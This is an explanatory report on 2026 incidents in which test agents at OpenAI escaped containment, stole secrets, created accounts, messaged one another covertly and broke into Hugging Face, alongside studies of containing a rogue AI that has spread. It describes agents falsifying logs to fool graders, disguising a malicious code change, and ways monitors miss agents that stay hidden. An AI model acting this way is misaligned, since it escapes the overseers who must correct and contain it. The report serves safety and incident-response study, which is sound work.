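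The alarm that day came at 12:03, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's storage, including some belonging to the security monitoring tool. At 17:34, an agent finally solved a task from the test.

Over the next few hours, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. OpenAI rebuilt the affected group of machines, along with its database and storage, and removed the package server from that research environment. By 23 July it had reported that every use of the research model's family was shut down, and it had locked away the weights. Six days later it found and shut down one more version, which few people had been using. Finding that version took nine days from when OpenAI traced the attack, even though OpenAI owned all the computers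 involved and nothing was hiding the version.

Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised machines and fixed the weaknesses that had let the agents in. It cancelled the stolen keys and began replacing others as a precaution. It also checked its published software and found no tampering.

### How long each step took

The table gives the number of days from each event to the later steps.

| Event | Somebody noticed | Responders stopped it | The public learned of it |
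|---|---|---|---|
| Agents start a message board at OpenAI, 12 May | about 14 | 54 | at most 85 |
| Agents take over the package server, 26 June | 1 | 9 | at most 61 |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, 11 July: Hugging Face's response | about 2 | 2 | 5 |
| The same break-in: OpenAI's response | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Agents take over cloud machines at OpenAI, 19 July | 0 | 1 | at most 17 |

For the events inside OpenAI, the last column gives the time until the company's talk at a security conference on 5 August or its report three weeks later. For OpenAI's response to the break-in, the second column gives the time until the company suspected its own agents.

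In May and June, the longest delays came after somebody had noticed a warning sign. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warnings that OpenAI missed and others that it failed to act on. By 27 June, responders had already connected the activity to the right test and to the message board, so a more sensitive alarm would not have helped. They needed to understand that agents secretly exchanging messages could be dangerous, and somebody had to be willing to stop the test. The designers of the Chernobyl reactor similarly knew about its fault for three years before the accident.

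OpenAI's new rules target this weakness. The company wants its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most severe alarms is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On 11 July, about eleven and a half hours passed between the first leak from Hugging Face's systems and the first command an agent ran on them. A response within an hour of the leak would have prevented most of the damage, provided the monitor had flagged the leak as serious.

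OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The company already knew the details of that attack, so its claim is better evidence that the monitoring would catch a repeat than that it would catch a new kind of attack. The monitoring also relies on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. The agents in July wrote openly about cheating and did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning, but a scheming system would have a motive to disguise it.

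### What AI contributed to the response

Besides raising the alarm, AI helped Hugging Face find out what had happened. The company used language models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions, much of it encrypted, and reconstructed the attack in hours rather than days. The reconstruction also helped with the repair. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after decoding the agents' traffic. Responders who relied on the plain search might have left stolen keys in use.

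Hugging Face first tried to analyze real attack commands with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the commands because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face now advises defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it. Wijk and colleagues encountered the same kind of filter while investigating at OpenAI, which then gave them a version of its model without the filter.

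The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' work, most of them extremely long, and only six days at OpenAI's offices. They used roughly $400,000 worth of computing to have GPT-5.6 Sol read the records, and they think the investigation would have been impossible in that time without it. But the AI analysts made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. For example, one agent used stolen keys to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description, and the AI's account did not make clear that the change was malicious.

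GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them, but they are not confident they would have noticed. An investigator that runs the same model as a suspect may share its blind spots and might also have a reason to protect it. Hugging Face avoided most of this problem by accident when it turned to another developer's model.

The July case therefore supports using AI for detection and investigation, but it provides less support for giving an AI system wide powers to remove another. OpenAI (2026) credits both Hugging Face's security team and its AI agents with stopping the activity. But those agents were defending their own company's machines, so nobody needed permission from outside the company.

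### Pauses, repairs and another escape

Anthropic's agents also got out, as OpenAI's had. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests that it had set up incorrectly, some as far back as April. Anadolu reported that a harmful software package published by one of the models had run on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of misbehaviour by agents across all the major AI companies.

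These failures led the companies to halt or delay some of their work. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (a kind of training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. At the end of August, Anthropic said that it had halted cyber tests by outside evaluators and had paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks.

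OpenAI also put risky tests behind two separate layers of network isolation, expanded the monitoring of models' reasoning to training and testing, and began rewarding models for staying within their limits in more of its training. It is building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers an alarm. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security had. In early July, the company had made its repair more or less as if only a faulty server were to blame, which would have given it no reason to change the training.

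These measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past the network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the run. Within five days it had disclosed the incident and announced a pause in all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

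The agent did much less before somebody intervened than the agents had in the events of May to July, and the company reacted to a far smaller warning. You would expect this if the company had learned to respond faster, although it still had not learned to keep its agents contained. But one more incident can't establish a trend, and this agent may have been less persistent than those in July.

Outsiders have few ways to check what the companies have learned. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed the questions for the METR investigation, and it could remove information that was not already public. The investigators describe the company as very forthcoming and stand by their conclusions. But their assignment excluded how the behaviour arose in training and how good OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were, which matter most for preventing a repetition. They also admit they knew while writing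 that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. METR wants independent researchers to investigate the causes of serious incidents, or at least to review the companies' own investigations.

The law might also give companies a reason to learn. Schneier, a security expert, asked why the United States was not prosecuting OpenAI under its computer crime law, and how the case differed from the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped. A reader replied that prosecutors had proved intent in the Morris case but would find that harder with OpenAI, because the company seemed reckless instead.

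### Reassurance or warning

A hopeful reader can point out that every part of recovery worked in the end. Hugging Face found the agents and shut them out, both companies rebuilt what the agents had damaged, and OpenAI traced the agents' behaviour to their training. Although the two companies had no plan for such a case, they identified the culprit within a week of the last attack. The incidents also support Christiano's claim that people can learn about alignment from the failures of systems too weak to cause a disaster. Before July, few people would have expected agents to organise on a server for software packages. OpenAI now watches for unauthorised contact between agents.

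But the conditions for recovery were unusually good. The agents sent commands to other companies' machines, but the models ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them all by ending the tests, without searching for copies elsewhere. Engineers at both companies could still use their tools, and the internet still worked. If an agent had moved its model's weights to a computer outside OpenAI's control, ending the tests would not have been enough.

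The agents also did little to resist the people who stopped them. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. When Hugging Face cancelled the keys, one agent assumed the service was down for maintenance and decided to wait. Another posted a note telling the others that a key no longer worked. The agents were trying to get a good score on a test, and continuing to run after it ended would not have helped them do that.

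The agents did hide some of their actions. They encrypted the data they stole, and their harmless-sounding description of the malicious code change could have misled any employee who read it. They also put a lot of work into falsifying the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in about 7% of the records they examined. All were small, obvious trials, and wherever the agents explained their purpose, it was to fool the scoring program rather than people. OpenAI writes that none of the falsification attempts it observed, in a review that included training runs, changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the faked entries in the records it gave the investigators, unless the two findings refer to different logs. In either case, agents that wanted to mislead human investigators could have used the same techniques.

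People detected the agents partly because the agents were careless. OpenAI discovered the takeover of its package server because the agents had overloaded it, and their activity on 19 July because they were using internal accounts in an unusual way. A system trying to stay hidden could send fewer messages and act more slowly. The known cases are the ones that somebody noticed, so they probably make agents seem easier to detect than they are.

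After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI found that models can be more than a hundred times less prone to such attacks when they run with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's users get. This suggests that ordinary safeguards help a lot. It also means that developers run their newest models with the fewest safeguards, before anybody knows what those models can do. If a future model could prevent people from correcting it, the first critical try might therefore happen during an internal test, weeks before anyone had to decide whether to release the model.

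## Studies of stopping a rogue AI that has spread and restoring what it damaged

In July 2026 OpenAI could stop its agents by ending the tests, because the models ran on its own computers. If a rogue AI copied its weights to machines elsewhere, people would have to find those machines, remove the copies and work out which computers they could still trust. Nobody has had to do this, so researchers have studied the separate steps on paper or in tests.

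### What an AI would need in order to spread

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), by Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes of METR, describes how a rogue AI could spread. First, a model gets beyond its developer's control, for example because somebody steals it or it copies itself. Its copies then earn or steal money, use it to get computing power, and run more copies. To escape the authorities, they spread across many small groups of computers and hide their communications.

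Clymer and colleagues calculated that copies of a rogue AI would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of one common kind of email fraud. If cloud companies checked their customers' identities, the copies could still get computing power by setting up shell companies or buying gaming graphics cards. The researchers found no decisive barrier to a rogue population that could do the work of thousands or even millions of people. But these were estimates of what very capable agents could do, and no agent had yet built such a population.

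In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which separately tests the skills a model would need to spread: obtaining resources, copying weights out of a protected system, starting copies on new machines and keeping them running. Given ten tries at each task, the best of the five models tested usually succeeded at least once on 15 of the 20 kinds of task. Models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread by themselves, but they had trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies running reliably. In December 2025 the institute reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% to about 60% in two years.

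Those models were much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, so their failures are weak evidence of what current systems can't do. The tests also measured ability rather than inclination. The agents of July 2026 showed some of the skills that would help a copy survive, but none is known to have copied a model's weights out of the company.

Whether a rogue AI keeps spreading depends on how fast it makes copies and how fast people remove them. Suppose there are 1,000 copies, and each makes another every ten days on average. If responders remove 20% of the copies each day, the number falls by about 10% a day, and only one is left after 66 days. If they remove only 5% a day, the number grows by 5% a day and reaches about 25,000 in the same time. A measure that slows the copying may still fail if it slows the responders too.

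### The worst case, as RAND defined it

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, is the most detailed public study of what people could do once a rogue AI has spread. Vermeer assumes that the AI has already spread around the world or is about to, that it threatens human well-being and the survival of the US government, and that it can function without people to maintain it.

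Vermeer considered only measures that could work worldwide and that the United States could take alone and quickly. This rules out many milder responses, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, as well as deterring the AI or bargaining with it. He also left out missile strikes on power plants and microwave weapons, because he thought they would be hard to use globally. His conclusions therefore apply to the worst case. If a rogue AI were still confined to a few known buildings, he would expect cutting off the electricity to be better than any of the measures he studied.

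### Nuclear explosions in space

A nuclear explosion high above the Earth sends an electromagnetic pulse to the ground. The United States could set off many such explosions to destroy the computers, communications and power lines that a rogue AI needs. The fast part of the pulse can reach 50,000 volts per metre, which would put 500 volts across a one-centimetre wire and could ruin small components connected to it. A slower part can damage the power grid.

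Vermeer estimates that each weapon's pulse would exceed three-quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it at that strength would take about 150 explosions. Each explosion would also disturb the atmosphere, and the next would have to wait an unknown length of time for the atmosphere to recover.

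The plan assumes, among other things, that the pulse would do enough damage, which nobody can establish without trying it. A metal-walled building without windows cuts the pulse to a tenth of its strength, and the data centres that matter most may be among the best protected buildings. The plan also assumes that the United States has enough suitable weapons and ways to deliver them.

The third assumption is that the attack would hurt the AI more than it hurt people. Long power lines pick up far more of the pulse than small devices, so the attack could black out hospitals and water plants while leaving shielded computers working. If the AI then recovered from its own backups or had shielded robots, people would have destroyed equipment they needed to fight it.

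The final assumption is that other nuclear powers would not retaliate. An American weapon exploding above another country would look like the start of a nuclear war, and its government would have very little time to decide whether the Americans were telling the truth about a rogue AI. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four assumptions would hold for a worldwide attack. A smaller attack on known data centres would need fewer weapons, but people who know where the data centres are can usually cut the power instead.

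### Turning off the internet

A global internet shutdown would aim to stop a rogue AI from copying itself to new machines or coordinating its existing copies. Vermeer examined three ways to do this, which responders could also combine.

The internet consists of many thousands of separate networks, whose operators continually tell one another which addresses they can reach. In the first method, the largest operators would all withdraw these announcements at once, leaving data without a route to its destination. A fault at one large American operator had a similar effect in 2020 and caused a major outage. The second method would attack the domain name system, which translates names such as web addresses into the numbers that computers use. The third would physically disconnect undersea cables and the buildings where networks exchange traffic.

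| Method | What responders would have to control | What would stop | How an AI might get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the routes | nearly all of the largest operators, most of them probably outside the United States | almost all traffic | set up new routes through smaller or private networks |
| Shut down the directory | the 12 organisations that run its central servers, nine of them based in the United States | most searches for an address, after about a day | use the numbers directly |
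| Disconnect cables and exchange buildings | hundreds of sites and thousands of workers | most traffic, if they disabled the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and the main cables | use satellites, private cables and connections within a country |

Shutting down the directory would probably be the easiest for the US government, because the three foreign organisations are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But it might also do the least harm to an AI. The directory lets people use names instead of long numbers they can't remember, and a program can store the numbers. Disconnecting the physical equipment would be harder to evade, but Vermeer thinks it couldn't be done completely in the time available.

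Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI. Every copy would still be on its machine, and people would have to find and remove them all without the internet or many of the payment, transport and emergency systems that rely on it. During the Morris worm outbreak of 1988, sites that disconnected from the network protected their machines but could not receive the repair.

Suppose, in the earlier example, that a shutdown stops all copying but also cuts the share of copies responders can remove each day from 5% to 2%. The number of copies would fall instead of rising, but getting from 1,000 copies to one would take about 11 months, and few countries could do without the internet for that long. A shutdown is therefore most useful if responders have already prepared another way to communicate and deliver repairs.

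### Software to fight software

Vermeer's last two options use AI against the rogue AI. His RAND colleague Edward Geist proposed the first, digital vermin. These programs would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up computing power on pointless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. They would have to be good at breaking into computers and change themselves quickly enough to survive the AI's attempts to remove them.

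Vermeer would like the vermin to have a kill switch so that people could get rid of them after the crisis. He treats it as optional, because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first. Some versions may also lose the switch by chance if the programs change as they copy themselves. Those versions would survive when somebody used it, and could leave people's computers full of vermin even after the AI was defeated.

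The second option is hunter/killer AI, which would enter the machines that the rogue AI had reached and remove it. Its aim is the most attractive of all the options because it could eradicate the AI without destroying the machines people depend on. It would need great skill at breaking into computers, the ability to beat an opponent that adapts, and either human control or goals that match people's own. Vermeer expects people to be able to provide the first, because the rogue AI would prove that a system with that skill can be built. He suspects that the other two may be incompatible, because a hunter that has to obey strict limits may lose to an opponent that has none, but may become a second rogue AI if those limits are removed.

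Limits such as human approval could greatly slow the hunter. Suppose the rogue AI is on a million machines and the hunter needs ten decisions approved to clean each one. If 1,000 people each approved one decision a minute for eight hours a day, they would need about three weeks, and the AI could move many times before they finished. They could save time by approving a method once and letting the hunter use it on every machine, but then one mistaken approval could damage a million machines. Welchia, the worm that removed another worm in 2003, disrupted networks in much this way.

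However, the defenders may have an important advantage in computing power. A rogue AI would have to steal or secretly rent it, often from many small machines, while the hunter could openly use whole data centres. Vermeer thinks this might make up for the limits on the hunter, if more computing power does make an AI better at such a fight. With more computing power, the defenders could run more copies of the hunter, examine more machines at once and test a repair before using it.

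More power would help less if all the hunters shared a weakness. If each search removes the AI from 99% of a million machines, and the misses are independent, three searches leave about one copy. But if one in every thousand machines is closed to the hunters, perhaps because it runs an unusual operating system, about 1,000 copies will remain however often they search. If the number of copies doubled every two weeks, a single surviving copy would become a million in about nine months.

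The defenders could also lose this advantage. They need electricity and control of their data centres, so they would have to act before the AI had taken either. Vermeer suggests using AI tools first, then an internet shutdown, and nuclear pulses only as a last resort. The order matters because a hunter can't reach other machines once people have shut down the network, and a government that panicked and used nuclear pulses first might destroy the data centres where the hunter runs.

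People would also have to choose a model to use as the hunter. The most capable one available might be the model that had gone rogue, or one closely related to it. Such a hunter might join the rogue AI instead of fighting it, as OpenAI's agents joined one another in July 2026. An older or more specialised model would be less likely to do so, but it would probably be weaker and would rely even more on its extra computing power.

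Whether to release a risky hunter depends on what else people could do. Suppose the hunter has a 50% chance of defeating the rogue AI, but would escape human control in 30% of the cases where it wins. If people would get no further chance after the hunter lost or escaped, releasing it would give them a 35% chance of recovering. That would make sense if their chance without it were 5%, but not if they still had a 60% chance of recovering by cutting the power to the right buildings. A frightened government might misjudge these odds, and a rogue AI seeking access to more machines could encourage the government to release the hunter.

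Some of the danger arises only if the hunter must break into machines without their owners' consent. Hugging Face's agents avoided this in July by defending only their own company's machines. If owners agreed in advance to let a hunter search their machines, it would need less hacking skill, and people could limit it to those machines. The rogue AI could still hide on the computers of owners who refused.

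Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than nuclear pulses or an internet shutdown, but he calls them "highly speculative". He had no working hunter AI to test and did not simulate a contest between two AI systems. His comparison is a judgement about which assumptions are least unrealistic, and testing a hunter AI on a closed network could change it. He concludes that existing tools probably could not defeat an AI that had spread worldwide, and that governments should focus on preventing that and on agreeing in advance how to respond.

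### Persuading people to shut it down

Most of the obstacles Vermeer identifies are technical, but a shutdown also needs the cooperation of many people. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano argued that a capable AI could exploit this by recruiting human allies and setting people with conflicting goals against one another, as Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*.

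A rogue AI could also hide who was responsible for what. If a government took over data centres or cut off networks, ordinary people might reasonably wonder whether it was fighting a rogue AI or using one as an excuse to seize power. The AI could delay a shutdown just by making some of the engineers, judges or soldiers unsure whether their orders were justified.

Physically disconnecting the internet would be especially vulnerable, since thousands of workers in many countries would have to do it. A shutdown over a false alarm would do enormous damage, so these workers should demand strong evidence before acting. But collecting that evidence would give the AI more time. Governments could shorten the delay by deciding in advance who may order a shutdown and what evidence they must show the workers.

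BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that, besides persuasion, Christiano described how an AI could attack computers, invent weapons and take over robots or other equipment. The text of his first lecture, published by Christiano and Wiblin, defines a takeover as a situation in which anyone trying to stop the AI systems would be as ineffective as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. None of the shutdown measures would work after such a takeover.

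Developers might also find it hard to stop before that point. Christiano thinks AI could go from having moderate effects to being superhuman in a few months. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, a summary by Mowshowitz, quotes his worry that a company that held back a dangerous system might have it stolen. Another government could then run the system even after the company had switched it off. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano therefore wants developers to stop improving their methods until they can protect their weights and research secrets. He would slow development now so that people can slow it further later.

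Christiano hopes that people can learn from weaker systems, and his pessimism about shutdown applies to the case where they have failed to learn enough. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he gave the lectures in a personal capacity. His argument concerns what a capable AI could do if it tried to resist, which the agents of July 2026 hardly did.

People might also have political options that Vermeer did not study. The forum post *non technical strategies for confronting a human level ai* describes a hypothetical model that flees its developer because it is afraid to build a more capable successor. Like people, the model has not solved the alignment problem, so the successor might not share its goals. Such an AI might stay at roughly human level for a while, which could give it a reason to bargain with people who were able to switch it off. The post treats kill switches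 as a source of leverage over it. Bargaining would be much less promising with a superintelligence that no longer feared being switched off.

### Knowing that every copy is gone

If responders defeated a rogue AI, they would need to know when to stop looking for copies. Finding no more would not prove that none remain. Suppose they inspect a million randomly chosen computers, using a test that never misses a copy, and find nothing. They can then be 95% confident that no more than about three computers in a million have one. If a billion computers could hold a copy, that limit is about 3,000 computers. If the test detects only half of the copies, the limit rises to about 6,000. A hiding AI would also avoid the computers that people were most likely to inspect.

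Running copies are easier to find than stored ones. A large model needs expensive chips and a lot of electricity, so investigators could check power bills, chip sales and data centres instead of examining every computer. But a copy of the weights on an unplugged disk uses no power and sends no messages. It can do nothing until somebody runs it, but a person who sympathised with the AI, or did not know what was on the disk, might run it.

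The eradication of smallpox shows how people can gain good evidence that something has stopped spreading and still overlook a stored copy. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, after teams had searched for more than two years without finding another natural case. The virus could not survive for long without infecting somebody, so a long period without cases was good evidence that it had stopped spreading. Yet in 2014 workers found forgotten vials, some still containing live virus, in a storage room near Washington.

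A rogue AI could deliberately stay silent for two years, so waiting would be much less reassuring than it was with smallpox. Even OpenAI needed nine days to find the last version of its research model, although nothing was hiding it. People might have to accept that they could never prove a rogue AI was gone. They could still watch the chips and data centres it would need to become dangerous again, much as the defenders against Conficker kept its creators from using machines that were still infected.

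### Which machines and backups to trust

Restoration normally begins with a backup from before the attack. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026), by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, lists "clean recovery baselines", meaning known good copies of a system, among the things operators should prepare in advance. It also recommends using each computing environment only once where possible, so that an agent can't leave anything behind for the next one. That would have helped at OpenAI, where later agents found keys and code that earlier ones had stored.

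To choose a backup, people have to know when the attack started. If a company keeps 90 days of backups and an AI entered its systems 120 days before anyone noticed, every backup may contain the AI's changes. An older copy would be safer, but restoring only that copy would lose all the records made since. The company could instead restore the old programs and add the newer records after checking them. Checking works better for a list of payments, which a bank can compare with its customers' own records, than for software.

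Some changes can survive a restoration because they are in the tools that people use to rebuild. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), the computer scientist Ken Thompson explained how this could happen with a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a computer can run. Somebody could alter a compiler so that it added a back door to certain programs and the same alteration to every new compiler it translated. Programmers could then read all of the written code, find nothing wrong and still produce a compiler with the alteration.

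In 2005, David Wheeler described a way to detect this. Programmers compile the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler. They use the resulting program to compile the same source code again, then compare the output with the suspect compiler. If everything works as it should, the two will be identical unless one contains something missing from the source code. The method fails if both original compilers have the same hidden alteration. A compiler on a disc from 2005 would be a good second compiler, because no AI of that time could have altered it and no later AI could rewrite the disc.

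After a global failure, engineers might have to start with a few old or isolated machines, use them to check the tools, and use the checked tools to rebuild everything else. The more people had relied on the AI in ordinary life, the slower this work would be. If a model had written most of a company's new code, as Claude does at Anthropic, and turned out to have been untrustworthy from the start, engineers could not choose a safe backup by the date of an attack. People would have to review the model's work or return to software from before they used it.

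AI could do much of the reviewing, but engineers would then need to trust the reviewer. They could use several models from different developers, or an old model whose weights had been in storage since before the failure. Responders also have to find the cause before they restart anything. OpenAI failed to do this when it cleaned its server in early July 2026.

### Rebuilding while an opponent remains

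Researchers who study societal collapse are often fairly hopeful about recovery. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that survivors of even a very severe catastrophe would probably rebuild, because they would have libraries, surviving tools to copy and the knowledge that an industrial society is possible. He uses Hiroshima as an example of how quickly people can restore a city. Luisa Rodriguez, who examined in 2020 whether a collapse would lead to extinction, thought that humanity would probably survive even if only about 800,000 people were left. MacAskill's main worry about a later recovery is that people have already burned much of the most accessible coal.

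These arguments mostly concern disasters that end. Survivors of a war, a plague or an asteroid impact have to deal with hunger, cold and one another, but after a rogue AI spread, it might still be monitoring the survivors. Hiroshima also recovered with help from the rest of Japan, which still had farms, railways and a government. A rogue AI that had spread everywhere might leave no outside region able to help.

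A rogue AI that stayed active could attack whatever the survivors needed most. Recovery depends on power stations, ports and grain stores, which are easy to find, and people who coordinated by radio would reveal where they were. Small farming communities might be safer, either because the AI failed to notice them or because it had no use for their land. They could survive for a long time without ever regaining control of their future, which would make the failure irreversible even though the AI was not trying to exterminate them.

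A stored copy of a defeated AI could become dangerous again if it survived the collapse. It would be harmless without working computers, but people would build those again as they restored industry. They might find the copy a century later, when nobody remembered why their ancestors had switched everything off. Survivors would therefore need to preserve an account of what had gone wrong along with the knowledge of how to make computers, and they might decide to rebuild with fewer or simpler ones.

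A failure that left most of society working would be very different. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, RAND's Jackson (2026) considers a future in which AI accidents are common but each falls well short of a national catastrophe. Following the sociologist Charles Perrow, he expects such accidents to be inevitable in systems whose parts are complicated and closely connected. He argues that a country that recovers well could gain more from AI than a rival that adopts it sooner, because it would lose less of the benefit to accidents. He also cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies already using AI claimed to have mature ways of governing autonomous agents.

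Jackson's argument supports spending on backups, manual controls and spare equipment even if nobody expects a superintelligence. These measures would also be useful at the start of a much larger failure. But he assumes a country can add up its losses and compare them with its gains, which makes no sense for a loss that ends the country.

### The failures that governments and companies have planned for

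The guidance by NIST, NSA and CISA contains ten voluntary practices in five stages. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. During training and testing, the operator normally owns or controls the computers. The table shows what would change if a rogue AI had already spread beyond them.

| Stage | Practices | Difficulty once an AI has spread |
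|---|---|---|
| Prepare | build technical controls; get staff and the organisation ready | the controls cover only the operator's own systems |
| Detect | watch for unexpected activity; check and protect the monitors | copies elsewhere run where the operator has no monitors |
| Respond | collect and analyse evidence; limit and shut down the activity | the operator has no right or ability to shut down other people's machines |
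| Recover | check and strengthen containment before restarting agents | the operator can secure its own machines while copies remain elsewhere |
| Report | work with affected parties; notify the government; inform the public | reports may have to travel over networks the AI can read or disrupt |

Much of the advice would have been useful in the summer of 2026. The agencies want operators to restrict agents to their intended communication channels, which OpenAI's agents evaded by leaving messages on a package server. They also advise operators to expect agents to find and use weaknesses often, to practise their response in drills, and to record near-misses, events that could easily have become incidents. Recording near-misses could have alerted managers to the message board of May and June, though this would have helped only if they acted on the warning.

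The agencies do consider harm outside computing, such as an agent moving machinery or transferring money without permission, and they advise operators to build ways to stop an agent quickly. But the most important requirement for a wider outbreak is copies of the weights, and the agencies' preparation advice there is to restrict the channels through which an agent could make them. According to The Vanguard USA, operators should start or resume training only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. At a company under commercial pressure, those leaders would be judging their own project, though the agencies also recommend bringing in independent auditors.

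AI companies have been planning for a larger event, but mainly for its political effects. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported in October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for the aftermath of a catastrophic AI event. According to the report, as reprinted in Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), the event would most likely be a cyberattack and could cut off banking, the internet or even power and water. The cause might be a swarm of agents that escaped from a test or a person who misused a model.

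The planning reportedly concentrates on educating members of Congress, so that the companies can influence the laws that would follow. This would work only if Congress could still meet and pass laws after the failure. OpenAI says its teams discuss many scenarios to be prepared and do not regard them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The companies may have unreported technical plans, but outsiders can't judge whether those would work.

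A proposal with support from both US parties would require a kill switch on advanced AI systems. The switch could help a developer that still controlled its model, and it might have saved OpenAI several hours on 19 July. It would do much less about models whose weights anyone can download, because anyone who runs one on their own computer can remove the switch. Ya Libnan reports that most cybersecurity professionals think only AI could deal with the harmful use of these models. If they are right, some form of defensive AI will be necessary long before anyone faces a superintelligence, and its developers could learn from this earlier use how much freedom it needs to be effective.

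## Crisis exercises and expert forecasts

Governments can rehearse their response to a rogue AI, and researchers can ask experts how likely one is to cause a disaster. Both methods rely on the judgement of people who have never seen such an event.

### A robot insurgency in two turns

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. The players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president. Each session lasted two hours and required no preparation. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. Eleven of the officials played in the fourth session, so the other three groups were mostly analysts.

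In the first turn, an attack of unknown origin has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. The agents do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

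In the first turn, the players wanted different responses depending on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work closely with China immediately to lock down networks, which the United States could hardly do while mobilising against China.

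Knowing who the attacker is can make a response more likely to succeed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the president thinks China and a rogue AI are equally likely to be responsible. The response suited to the real attacker works 60% of the time and the other works 10%, so choosing immediately gives a 35% chance of success. Spending a week to identify the attacker is better only if the right response will still work more than 35% of the time after the delay, which it may not if an AI is spreading. A rogue AI could also leave false evidence against China. OpenAI needed nine days to trace the July attack to its own agents, even though nothing suggests that the agents tried to frame anyone.

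The players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These measures could give time for an investigation. But fear of further attacks made the players favour more aggressive action before they knew who was responsible.

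### Tools the players did not have

In the second turn, players in all four sessions wanted to attack the rogue agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which Vermeer, one of the exercise's designers, has examined elsewhere. The table lists the main capabilities the players found they lacked.

| Capability | Purpose | Difficulty |
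|---|---|---|
| Rapid analysis of AI models and attacks | find out whose agents these are, whether the attack was deliberate, and how to counter it | most of the experts work for private companies |
| Targeted shutdown | stop the most dangerous machines without stopping all of them | many companies, some of them foreign, would have to help |
| Tools for a counterattack | remove or disable the agents | the players did not know what would work |
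| Secure communications | coordinate with companies and allies | the agents may control the usual networks |
| Backup systems | keep finance, food supply and health care going | somebody has to build them before the crisis |
| A private channel to China | organise a joint response | it is hard to set up within days |

Some players in every session thought the country would need AI to defend itself against AI-enabled attacks, and they wanted a plan to keep developing it during a crisis. This development could conflict with the plan to isolate data centres, since the defensive AI would need some of the same computers. In two sessions, players disagreed about whether to encourage ordinary people to destroy dangerous machines. Some thought the scale of the threat might justify it, while others feared that people would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

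Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to the rogue agents. However, RAND's designers had decided in advance that the agents would spread worldwide, and the players could not test countermeasures. Their pessimism is therefore better evidence of how unprepared the government was than of what an AI could do. The four groups' agreement that several tools were missing is more informative, though they all responded to much the same story. Smith and colleagues plan to give some future players such tools, including a quick way to identify the attacker, to see whether the tools help.

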